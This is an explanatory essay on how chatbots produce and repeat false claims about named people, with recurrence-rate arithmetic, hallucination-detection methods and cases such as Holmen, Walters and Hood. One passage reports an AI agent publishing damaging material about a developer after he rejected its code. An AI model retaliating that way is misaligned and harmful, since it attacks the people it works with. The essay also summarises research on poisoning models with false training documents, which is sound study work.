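# How long false claims about a named person last in AI systems

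## Where a false claim comes from and what it means for it to last

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes make false claims about people, from a wrong birthday to an invented murder conviction. Some of these claims appear only once, while others come back nearly every time anyone asks, for years. The difference depends largely on where the claim came from, because an answer passes through several stages and a falsehood can enter at more than one of them.

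### How a chatbot answers "Who is [name]?"

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The weights then stay the same until the developer retrains or edits the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first, the model's predictions of the next word are largely random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the weights slightly until the model predicts words like "right" and "around" as likely continuations.

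*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats what a model has learned about a person as statistical associations between a subject, a property and a value (a name, "born in", a town). A false association has the same form as a true one, and the model's arithmetic handles both in the same way. This process doesn't produce a list of facts about people, and OpenAI says the weights hold no copies of the training text. OpenAI's claim is a bit too strong, since models can sometimes reproduce passages from that text, but it fairly describes how most facts get in.

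To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

How much the differences between answers matter depends on the person. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the program set to take the most likely token every time. He still got 80 different answers, because the load on a server changes how it groups requests, which changes the rounding errors. All 1,000 answers agreed up to the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New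 York City". Both are right, so for someone that famous, only the wording varied at this point. For someone obscure, the probabilities may spread over a dozen towns, and then the birthplace itself changes from answer to answer.

A model can also decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what the company's researchers found inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Declining turned out to be the default: a circuit that produces "not enough information" stays on unless something suppresses it. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, and these suppress the refusal. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them. When the researchers switched the "known answer" features on by hand, the model stated, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can happen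 by itself when the model recognises a name and has learned nothing else about its owner. It then fills the gap with something plausible. (The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this is a partial picture.)

Many chatbots can also look things up, which is called retrieval. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how this works in ChatGPT. ChatGPT may start a search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into targeted queries for search providers, reviews the first results and sometimes sends more specific queries. The model then writes its answer using the results, often with links. OpenAI warns that results and citations may be out of date or wrong. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and the retrieved text is available only in that conversation.

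Finally, AI systems can have filters, which are software outside the model. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, describes OpenAI's filters. They check both the user's question and the model's answer against a blocklist of people's names or other verified details. If they find a match, ChatGPT won't respond to the question or won't display the detail. OpenAI can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest.

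### Four sources of a false claim

A false claim can first enter during sampling. When the model has little information about a person and doesn't decline to answer, the program generates a plausible continuation that no source supports. This is called confabulation. It seems to be what happened when ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user, had murdered two of his children, a case the privacy group noyb describes in *AI hallucinations* (2025).

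A model can also store a falsehood in its weights and repeat it consistently without looking anything up. Training on false documents can cause this. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content, and at a dose of 1,000 documents the models chose the false answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. The questions were about capital cities, and few private people are the subject of a thousand false articles, so I read this as proof that training can instill a false claim, not as an estimate of how often it does.

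A stable error can also form without false documents. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models by asking which of several scientists fitted a description. The wrong answers came largely from real associations, such as a scientist's link with an institution or an award, that overrode the one detail in the question that determined the answer.

Confabulations and claims held in the weights can look identical, but asking the same question many times in different words can tell them apart. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), two versions of the same Llama model made the same mistake on a medical question, but one changed its answer when the wording changed and the other gave the same wrong answer throughout. Measuring a model's uncertainty can catch the unstable kind of error but misses the stable kind, because the model shows no uncertainty to measure. The difference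 is a matter of degree, though, because a confabulation can also be fairly consistent, as Batkin's invented chess career suggests.

When a model uses retrieval, the false claim comes from a web page. The page may be out of date, mistaken, or about somebody else with the same name, so the model's summary can be accurate to the page and still be false about the person.

The remaining source is attack material, which someone publishes on purpose to damage a named person. In 2026, for example, an AI agent published such material about the software developer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Attack material isn't strictly a separate stage, because it reaches an answer through retrieval or, if a later training run includes it, through the weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) sorts information into seven states, including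 retrieved, inferred and generated, and defines none of them by intent. But intent matters a good deal to how long a claim lasts, because the author of an honest mistake may correct it on request, whereas an attacker can post it again somewhere else.

### Three senses of lasting

A false claim can last in three ways. One model can keep repeating it across queries, it can reappear in the model's next version or a competitor's product, and it can stay on web pages regardless of what models now output.

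A false claim can stay online after newer AI models stop producing it. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied the names that models give to made-up experts. Claude models paired an "Elena Vasquez" with a "Marcus Chen" in unrelated documents far more often than chance would predict, while Gemini models favoured a different pair. The names also varied by version, and new releases suppressed the old ones, so a name that persisted within one model often didn't carry over to others. The documents stayed online, however, and some of the invented experts gained research groups on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. No one's reputation suffers in this case because the experts don't exist, but a false claim about a real person can follow the same path.

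Errors sometimes occur across providers. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions, and every model made errors on those with a false premise. "Why did she go to prison?" has a false premise if she never went.

### Counting exposures

To compare the four sources, it helps to have a single quantity:

**expected exposures = the sum over time of (queries about the person) × (recurrence rate at that time)**

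The recurrence rate is the share of answers to a given question that contain the false claim. In a made-up example, 20 people a month ask a chatbot about a local dentist. If the model invents a claim that appears in 5 percent of answers, and a new model replaces it after six months, the claim produces 20 × 0.05 × 6 = 6 exposures. A claim in the weights that appears in 90 percent of answers over the same six months produces 108. A claim from a web page that stays up for five years, and appears in 60 percent of answers, produces 720.

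In real cases, the rate at which a chatbot repeats a claim depends on the question. "Who is she?" may bring it out less often than "Has she been in trouble?" Rates differ between chatbots, so a full count would add up the totals for each. The rate and the number of people asking can also rise together, because an accusation makes people curious about its target just when the page carrying it is new.

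A confabulated claim usually has a low recurrence rate from the start, because the model could have invented many other claims instead. The rate stays about the same while the model and its settings do, and changes with a new version. The chance that the model invents some damaging claim can be much higher than the chance that it invents any particular one.

When a false claim is in a model's weights, the model repeats it at a rate that starts high and stays flat, because the weights stay the same and a correction published elsewhere doesn't reach them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which gave confident answers that failed to account for corrections and retractions in the scientific record. When the developer replaces the model, the rate may fall to zero or carry over to the new one, depending largely on the new training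 data.

The rate for a retrieved page is zero until a search service finds it. After that, the rate depends on the page's ranking and how often the chatbot searches, so it can fluctuate from week to week. A new model version may make little difference if it reads the same page. The rate falls if the page is changed or removed, or if better pages outrank it. The rate for attack material follows a similar pattern, but it can climb again after each removal, and copies that end up in training data can preserve the claim in the model's weights.

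A filter can bring the rate at which a false claim appears close to zero at one provider without removing its cause. Deleting a single answer does even less because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, the model can regenerate the error on the next prompt. This is part of why rectification, the legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, is so awkward to apply.

### When the answers stop and the harm doesn't

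Exposures measure how often a system produces a claim, not how long the harm lasts once someone has believed or copied it. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web for information about people, but someone who saw the earlier answer may still believe there was some truth in it. A single exposure can be enough to cause harm if the reader is deciding on a job application. Later changes to the model also don't remove copies of the claim from emails or personnel files.

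Readers often have no good way to catch the error when they read it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in one test ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project. When the investigators asked it to confirm this, it repeated the claim. They concluded that checking such statements without cited sources was neither practical nor feasible, because the information could have come from almost any source or from none.

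### Private people and public figures

Models make things up more often about subjects that are rare in their training data, which *PhantomBench* (2026) calls well established. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which used citations to measure how widely known a paper is, found that models named the wrong authors more often for papers with fewer citations. Most private people appear in training data even less often than academics. Staufer adds that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together, which limits their ability to reconstruct details unique to one person.

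Fame also affects the kind of error a model makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers into correct ones, errors based on real associations with the subject, and errors with no such basis. For the least-known subjects, 5 percent of answers were correct, 1 percent were errors of association and 94 percent were unconnected errors. For the best-known, the shares were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Errors of association therefore made up about 1 in 100 mistakes about obscure subjects and nearly 3 in 10 about famous ones. These errors also seem likely to be the more stable kind. If so, most false claims about a private person will change from answer to answer, while a larger share of those about a public figure will persist.

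Fame only partly explains models' errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one GPT setting's error rate fell from 10.87 to 5.11 percent when at least one candidate was very famous, but when models made errors, they weren't simply picking the more famous name.

Published accuracy figures are of little use for judging what AI systems claim about private people, because a test needs an answer key and nobody has written one for most private people. The Canadian report cites OpenAI's PersonQA test, which covers publicly accessible facts about individuals. Without web access, the models tested got between 15.5 and 70 percent right. For GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, the report cites much lower error rates on biographies, 3.7 percent without browsing and 1.0 percent with it, but those biographies were of notable figures.

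Retrieval is also riskier for people who have little written about them. A false page about a dentist may be most of what a search finds, whereas one about a head of state would be among thousands. Politicians also have journalists, opponents and staff who notice mistakes. The dentist may be the only person who knows the claim is false, and is unlikely to see the answer when a prospective employer asks an AI system about them.

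## Invented claims that change from one answer to the next

A model with almost no information about a person will often answer questions about them anyway. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

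### Facts that appear once in training

A model can learn to spell a rare word from general patterns in spelling, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because a birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. A birthday could be any of 365 dates, and the model can't tell which is right unless the right one was in its training text.

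The paper makes this precise by using the model as a classifier. The classifier takes a list of statements, half true and half random falsehoods, and labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones when it writes.

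How often it does so depends on how many facts the training data lack, and there is a neat way to estimate that from the facts the data contain:

**singleton rate = (questions answered exactly once in the training data) ÷ (number of training examples)**

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20 percent of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday isn't there at all. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model fresh from this first stage of training to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. (The birthdays that appear once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number indicates how many others are missing.)

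The full theorem subtracts some corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here W is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration (how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies). With 364 wrong dates and, say, 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points. A singleton rate of 20 percent then implies an error rate of at least 18 percent minus δ. Training tends to keep δ small, because a miscalibrated model could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

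Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out the user's question and the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds to the 2023 result.

The theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, although it wouldn't be a calibrated model of its training text.

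The argument also fits birthdays better than accusations, because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. Very few people have committed murder, so a model that matched real-world frequencies would almost never call an unfamiliar person a murderer. But the web isn't a representative sample of the world. Private people often get into the news because something terrible has happened, and a model trained on such articles may produce a similar story about an unfamiliar name. This mechanism is a conjecture, and the theorem doesn't give a rate for invented crimes.

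### Tests that reward guessing

After this first stage, developers train their models further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained an invented claim.

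Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question, instructing the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The blind guess at a birthday would now lose almost 9 points on average, so declining is better.

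This half of the paper is less secure than the theorem, because the survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess exists but doesn't measure how much guessing results from it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal default was to decline to answer, which suggests that further training can discourage guessing, at least about names the model doesn't recognise.

If the argument is right, chatbots can keep guessing even when their specific guesses change. For example, a new version of a chatbot may still make up birthdays for obscure people but give each person a different date than the previous version did.

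### Measuring how much the answers disagree

Asking a model the same question again often exposes a guess, because a guessed answer tends to change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number from which the program's random choices start. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly and sometimes got a single letter wrong.

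The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" shouldn't count as a disagreement about the capital of France. So the method first samples several answers, usually ten, and then has a language model judge which of them imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions go into the same group. The last step computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

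**semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)**

The sum runs over the different meanings c. In the simpler version of the method, p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. The standard version uses the model's own probabilities, which some companies don't reveal.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times where a local dentist was born. It answers Leeds four times, York three times, Hull twice and Bradford once. The semantic entropy is

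−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

The score would have been 0 if all ten answers had named the same town, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had named a different one. A score of 1.28 is a good reason to distrust all four towns, even if one of them is right.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that the method scored 0.790, while entropy over the exact wording scored 0.691. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 each question three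 more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Those 21 people are still far better documented than a typical private person. Like other measures of uncertainty, the method misses errors that stay the same from one answer to the next. It also sometimes raises a false alarm, for example when some answers gave a full date and others gave only the year.

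Semantic entropy can also miss a rare false accusation, even one that matters greatly to the person accused, because it measures how much the answers vary overall. Suppose nine of the ten answers describe the dentist accurately and one says she went to prison for fraud. The entropy is only 0.33, a low score, because the answers mostly agree.

Newer methods can look at smaller pieces of an answer. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* estimates how often each word of an answer, or a close synonym, appears in other samples from the same model. "Prison" would stand out if it appeared in only one biography out of ten. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* proposes a different measure of how much answers vary, but it also identifies confabulation by incompatible answers to the same question. All of these methods can miss a rare claim, because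 they need the accusation, or at least some disagreement, to appear in the samples.

### Inventions that come back

Models repeat some inventions much more consistently than invented birthdays. The best measurements come from programming, where models recommend software packages (ready-made code that programmers install by name) that don't exist. Researchers can count hundreds of thousands of these inventions because anyone can check a name against a public registry. They have a practical reason to count them, since an attacker can register an invented name and wait for programmers to install whatever is there.

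In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back in all ten answers 43 percent of the time and in none 39 percent of the time. It came back more than once in 58 percent of cases, which leaves only about 3 percent in which it came back exactly once.

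Changing how the model samples didn't help. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted it to more likely tokens, it invented packages slightly more often. The false name was often the model's most probable continuation, so excluding improbable tokens didn't remove it. Few of the names were simple misspellings, since only 13 percent differed from a real package's name by two characters or fewer.

The models in that experiment are now old, but the problem remains. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. That was about the level of the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov took one answer per prompt, so these figures show how often models invent packages and not how often a particular invention recurs.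 (All five models did invent 104 of the same names.)

In the same data, GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it mentioned than any other model, but it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package, 2.15 percent, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Similarly, a chatbot that often declines to discuss private people can make fewer false claims about them without being more accurate when it does answer.

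An invented accusation against a person should usually be less likely to recur from one answer to the next than an invented software package, because a request for code largely determines the package's name. If someone wants a program that converts weather data, "weather-converter" is an obvious name to invent, and it will be just as obvious the next time. The question "Who is Jane Smith?" contains nothing that points to fraud rather than arson. A leading question such as "Why did Jane Smith lose her licence?" reduces the difference because it supplies part of the story.

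The split between fixed and fleeting inventions probably carries over in some form, as Batkin's consistent chess career suggests. If so, the false claims people notice will tend to be more persistent than most. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about themselves once. The chatbot has a 2 percent chance of making a certain false claim about 98 of them, and a 90 percent chance for the other two. On average, about 2.0 people in the first group and 1.8 in the second will see a false claim. The two people with a persistent claim would then account for nearly half of the false claims seen, so someone who has seen a false claim once shouldn't assume it was a fluke.

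High certainty doesn't rule out an invented answer either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took trivia questions that small open models consistently answered correctly and put them in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They then collected the wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 percent of these were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The pattern also held when the researchers measured certainty by semantic entropy.

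These experiments cover only questions for which the model had the right answer, which is seldom the case with a private person. The effect of the setting does carry over, though. Simhi and colleagues compared the school-project version with one about two students taking a test. Of the questions a model got wrong in at least one version, it got only 30 to 50 percent wrong in both. The confident errors overlapped more than chance would predict. In one test with a Llama model, 27 percent of them appeared in both versions, compared with under 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

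*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers that a model gives with unusually high confidence "delusions", and reports that they persist despite counterevidence and are harder to remove. Such a claim behaves less like a confabulation and more like a claim stored in the model's weights.

### How many times to ask

Someone who has seen a false claim about themselves will naturally ask the chatbot again, and may be relieved when the claim doesn't come back. A few clean answers are weak evidence, though. If a claim has a recurrence rate r and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

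**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

If a chatbot makes a false accusation in 2 percent of its answers about a person, that person could ask it ten times and still have an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing the accusation. But if fifty employers, clients and neighbours each ask once, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one of them will see it.

| Recurrence rate | Chance that ten tests miss the claim | Chance that fifty queries produce it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
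|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 39% | 299 |
| 2% | 82% | 64% | 149 |
| 10% | 35% | 99% | 29 |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 100% | 5 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a run of clean answers, meaning answers without the claim. A tester needs about 300 clean answers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5 percent. As an approximation, n clean answers put the rate below 3/n. The exact calculation is better for short runs. After ten clean answers, the rate could still be as high as about 26 percent.

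This holds only if the answers are independent, so each query needs a new conversation with the chatbot's memory off. Within one conversation, the model continues from text that includes its earlier answer, so it tends to repeat a false claim, and asking "Are you sure?" ten times doesn't produce ten independent answers. When the Canadian regulators asked ChatGPT to confirm its false statement about an academic, it repeated the claim.

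Because the rate depends on the question, a clean run also covers only the wording the tester used. Thirty clean answers to each of ten wordings would show that the average rate across them is below 1 percent, but any one wording could still have a rate of up to about 9.5 percent. The tester also can't try every question that a suspicious employer might type. The result no longer applies once the provider changes the model or its settings.

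Test results also depend on which claims the tester counts. Suppose a model could invent 40 different accusations about the dentist, each in 0.5 percent of answers, with never more than one in the same answer. Fifty queries would have only a 22 percent chance of producing the particular accusation she first saw, yet one answer in five would contain an invented accusation against her. A tester who looks only for the original claim would conclude that the problem had nearly gone away.

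### The murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen's case shows how specific an invented claim can be. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority, he asked ChatGPT only "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son, that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum sentence, and that the case had shocked the country.

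No one had ever accused Holmen of a crime, and he wasn't a public figure. But he does come from Trondheim and has three children, all sons, and the gap between the boys' ages in the story was close to the real one. These details made the story worse, because much of it would have matched what an acquaintance knew of him.

The source of the true details is unclear. The town could be a coincidence, since a Norwegian name makes a Norwegian setting likely and Trondheim is one of the country's largest cities. Three sons and a similar age gap are harder to explain by chance. The model may have picked up some information about the family from its training data and invented the rest, in which case a single answer contained both memorized facts and confabulation.

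The published evidence for the murder story is one ChatGPT answer, with no count of how often ChatGPT repeated it. Calling the story a confabulation is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because there was no such case for the training data to describe. It is much less certain how persistent the story was, since models often repeat the software packages they invent.

The story stopped appearing after OpenAI brought in a new model that searches the web when someone asks who a person is. Search gives the model pages to work from, which leaves less for it to make up. But the model and the search feature changed together, and noyb can't tell which ended the claim. The complaint says only that web search might make a repeat less likely, while noyb's public statement says that ChatGPT has stopped making the claim but warns that the false data may still be in the system. The update changed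 later answers, but the original conversation was still available at its permanent link when noyb filed the complaint.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT made the false claim to a single user, who didn't believe it. Mark Walters hosts two national radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state.

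OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) goes through the chat logs. It is one party's account, but it quotes from the record. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In a new conversation he gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet, which was true of that version. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. On his next try, ChatGPT named the treasurer as Mark Walters, and it produced a paragraph about Walters when Riehl asked for the one in the complaint.

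The model had no document to summarise, so it invented a plausible lawsuit, in which it could easily have named someone else. It then answered each request for more detail by building on its previous invention.

The next day Riehl and Walters each re-entered the same prompts word for word, and the accusation didn't reappear. OpenAI told the court that there was no evidence of ChatGPT ever repeating the error. That is true, but if each man tried once, two answers without the accusation rule out only recurrence rates above about 78 percent. Their failure to reproduce the claim fits a one-off invention best, but even if the claim appeared in half of all answers, two tries would miss it a quarter of the time.

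On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman sets out her reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, and each was enough to defeat the claim. The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings to him that it made mistakes, its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and he had seen it invent things before. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

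Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up, but the judge replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found that OpenAI had gone to considerable lengths to reduce such errors. Walters couldn't recover damages either. He conceded that the answer hadn't harmed him, and Georgia law ruled out punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

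Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much, and notes that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody can win this kind of lawsuit. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the ruling rests on Georgia law and American free-speech principles. Much of the ruling also depended on the reader, Riehl, who had the real complaint in front of him and knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. An employer who asks about a job applicant usually has neither advantage, so a court might see that reader differently.

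Riehl never published the accusation, but he emailed screenshots of it to the head of the foundation. It might have gone no further without the lawsuit, which put it into court filings and national news reports. It remains there, now with a clear statement that it was false.

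## False claims held in a model's weights

The accusation against Walters didn't come back when two people re-entered the prompts that had produced it. At about the same time, more than one person came across another false accusation from ChatGPT. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told Brian Hood, mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, that the chatbot had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal.

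In 2005, Hood was the chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He alerted the authorities. The bribes were meant to win contracts for printing banknotes, according to iTnews' *Reserve Bank whistleblower alleges ChatGPT defamation*. Sands (2023), in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, reports that ChatGPT instead said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and been sentenced to prison. Hood told the Australian newspaper The Courier that ChatGPT put the sentence at 30 months, in answers of five or six paragraphs, some of which were completely correct.

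ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so the error didn't come from a page it had just retrieved. Several people seem to have seen the same reversal of Hood's role, so it probably wasn't a one-off invention. But no one has published a count of how often ChatGPT repeated the claim, so its presence in the model's weights is an inference.

### How a falsehood becomes stable

News reports about the scandal would have put Hood's name close to words such as "bribery", "charged" and "guilty". A model can learn from them that Hood was connected to the bribery case without learning what he did in it. Most people named in reports of a bribery case are suspects, so the model is more likely to guess that he was an offender. If this is what happened, the error was stable because it was mostly true, since every sample correctly linked Hood to the scandal and got only his role wrong. A model could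 make the same mistake about witnesses, victims and lawyers.

A model can also merge two people who share a name, since its training text usually doesn't mark which Jane Smith an article is about. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) deals with this problem when writing out a model's knowledge as a database. One of its test cases involves two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart, one of whom married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622. Dates make that merger easy to spot, but two living accountants with the same name in the same city might not differ in such an obvious way.

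Similar mix-ups are common. *FactNet* (2026) tested models without web access on 2,000 facts from a large database. Of the wrong answers, 34 percent confused entities with similar names, 28 percent gave the wrong date (such as a date of death instead of a date of birth), and 24 percent got a number wrong. The test didn't measure how many of these errors the models would repeat if asked again.

Repetition in training data can also lead a model to hold a false claim. According to research reviewed in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025), models memorise more of what their training data repeat, and larger models memorise more than smaller ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how repeated falsehoods affect facts that a model already gets right. They continued training four small Qwen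 models on statements about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements.

When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the rate was 27 to 33 percent. At 90 percent or more, it was above 55 percent for every model. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models had mostly switched directly from the right answer to the wrong one. Their answers tended to stay stable for a long stretch and then change quickly.

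These results suggest that the balance of true and false statements about a fact matters a good deal. As with search results, a false article about a dentist may have little competition. The dentist has some protection, because a model may never learn something that it saw only once. She loses it if dozens of websites copy the article. (This is an extrapolation from capital cities and hockey pucks. Specialised facts changed less than familiar ones in the experiment, so facts about private people may behave differently.)

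### Telling a held claim from a confabulation

If a model holds a claim in its weights, it should repeat that claim when a tester asks the same question again, rewords it, or translates it into another language. The tester has to turn web search off first, because a chatbot that finds the claim on a web page can repeat it just as consistently.

A change of language is the hardest of these tests to interpret. Churina and colleagues found that falsehoods they had trained into models carried over to new kinds of question, but only imperfectly to other languages. A chatbot making the same accusation in English and Norwegian is therefore good evidence that the model holds the claim. A Norwegian answer without the accusation is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't hold it, because the claim may be stored in a form that mainly English questions bring out.

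A leading question supplies part of the story, so it can make a confabulation look like a held claim. A tester can check for this by asking the same question about invented people with similar names. Suppose the tester asks "Why did Jane Smith go to prison?" 40 times, then asks it 40 times about invented people. If a fraud conviction appears in 36 answers about Smith and 2 about the others, the model has probably linked it to her. If it appears in 36 and 33, the wording of the question is causing most of the fraud answers.

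A model can repeat a claim it made up, such as Batkin's chess career, as consistently as one it learned in training, so consistency doesn't show where a claim came from. The model will keep repeating either kind of claim until the developer changes the weights or adds a filter.

### Measuring what a model holds about a person

A model's weights contain no entry on Brian Hood that a developer could read. A developer can instead measure how much more probability the model assigns to one statement about a person than to others. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to do this.

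WikiMem covers 243 properties of people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of", from Wikidata, the public database related to Wikipedia. Each property has sentence templates (more than 5,000 in all) and 100 alternative values taken from other people. To test whether a model has stored that someone is a biologist, the method compares a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist" with versions that replace "biologist" with "nurse", "carpenter" or another profession.

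For each sentence, it computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model finds the sentence probable and high when it doesn't. Comparing raw NLLs would be misleading, because some values are likely for anybody and some names suggest an answer. A model needn't know anything about a particular Arve to guess that he is Norwegian. WikiMem therefore corrects the score for person h and value v in two ways:

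**score(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]**

Here h₀ is a generic subject ("This person"), and h′ runs over lookalike names such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Staufer sets α to 1, in which case the generic terms cancel and the formula becomes much simpler:

**score(h, v) = average NLL(h′, v) − NLL(h, v)**

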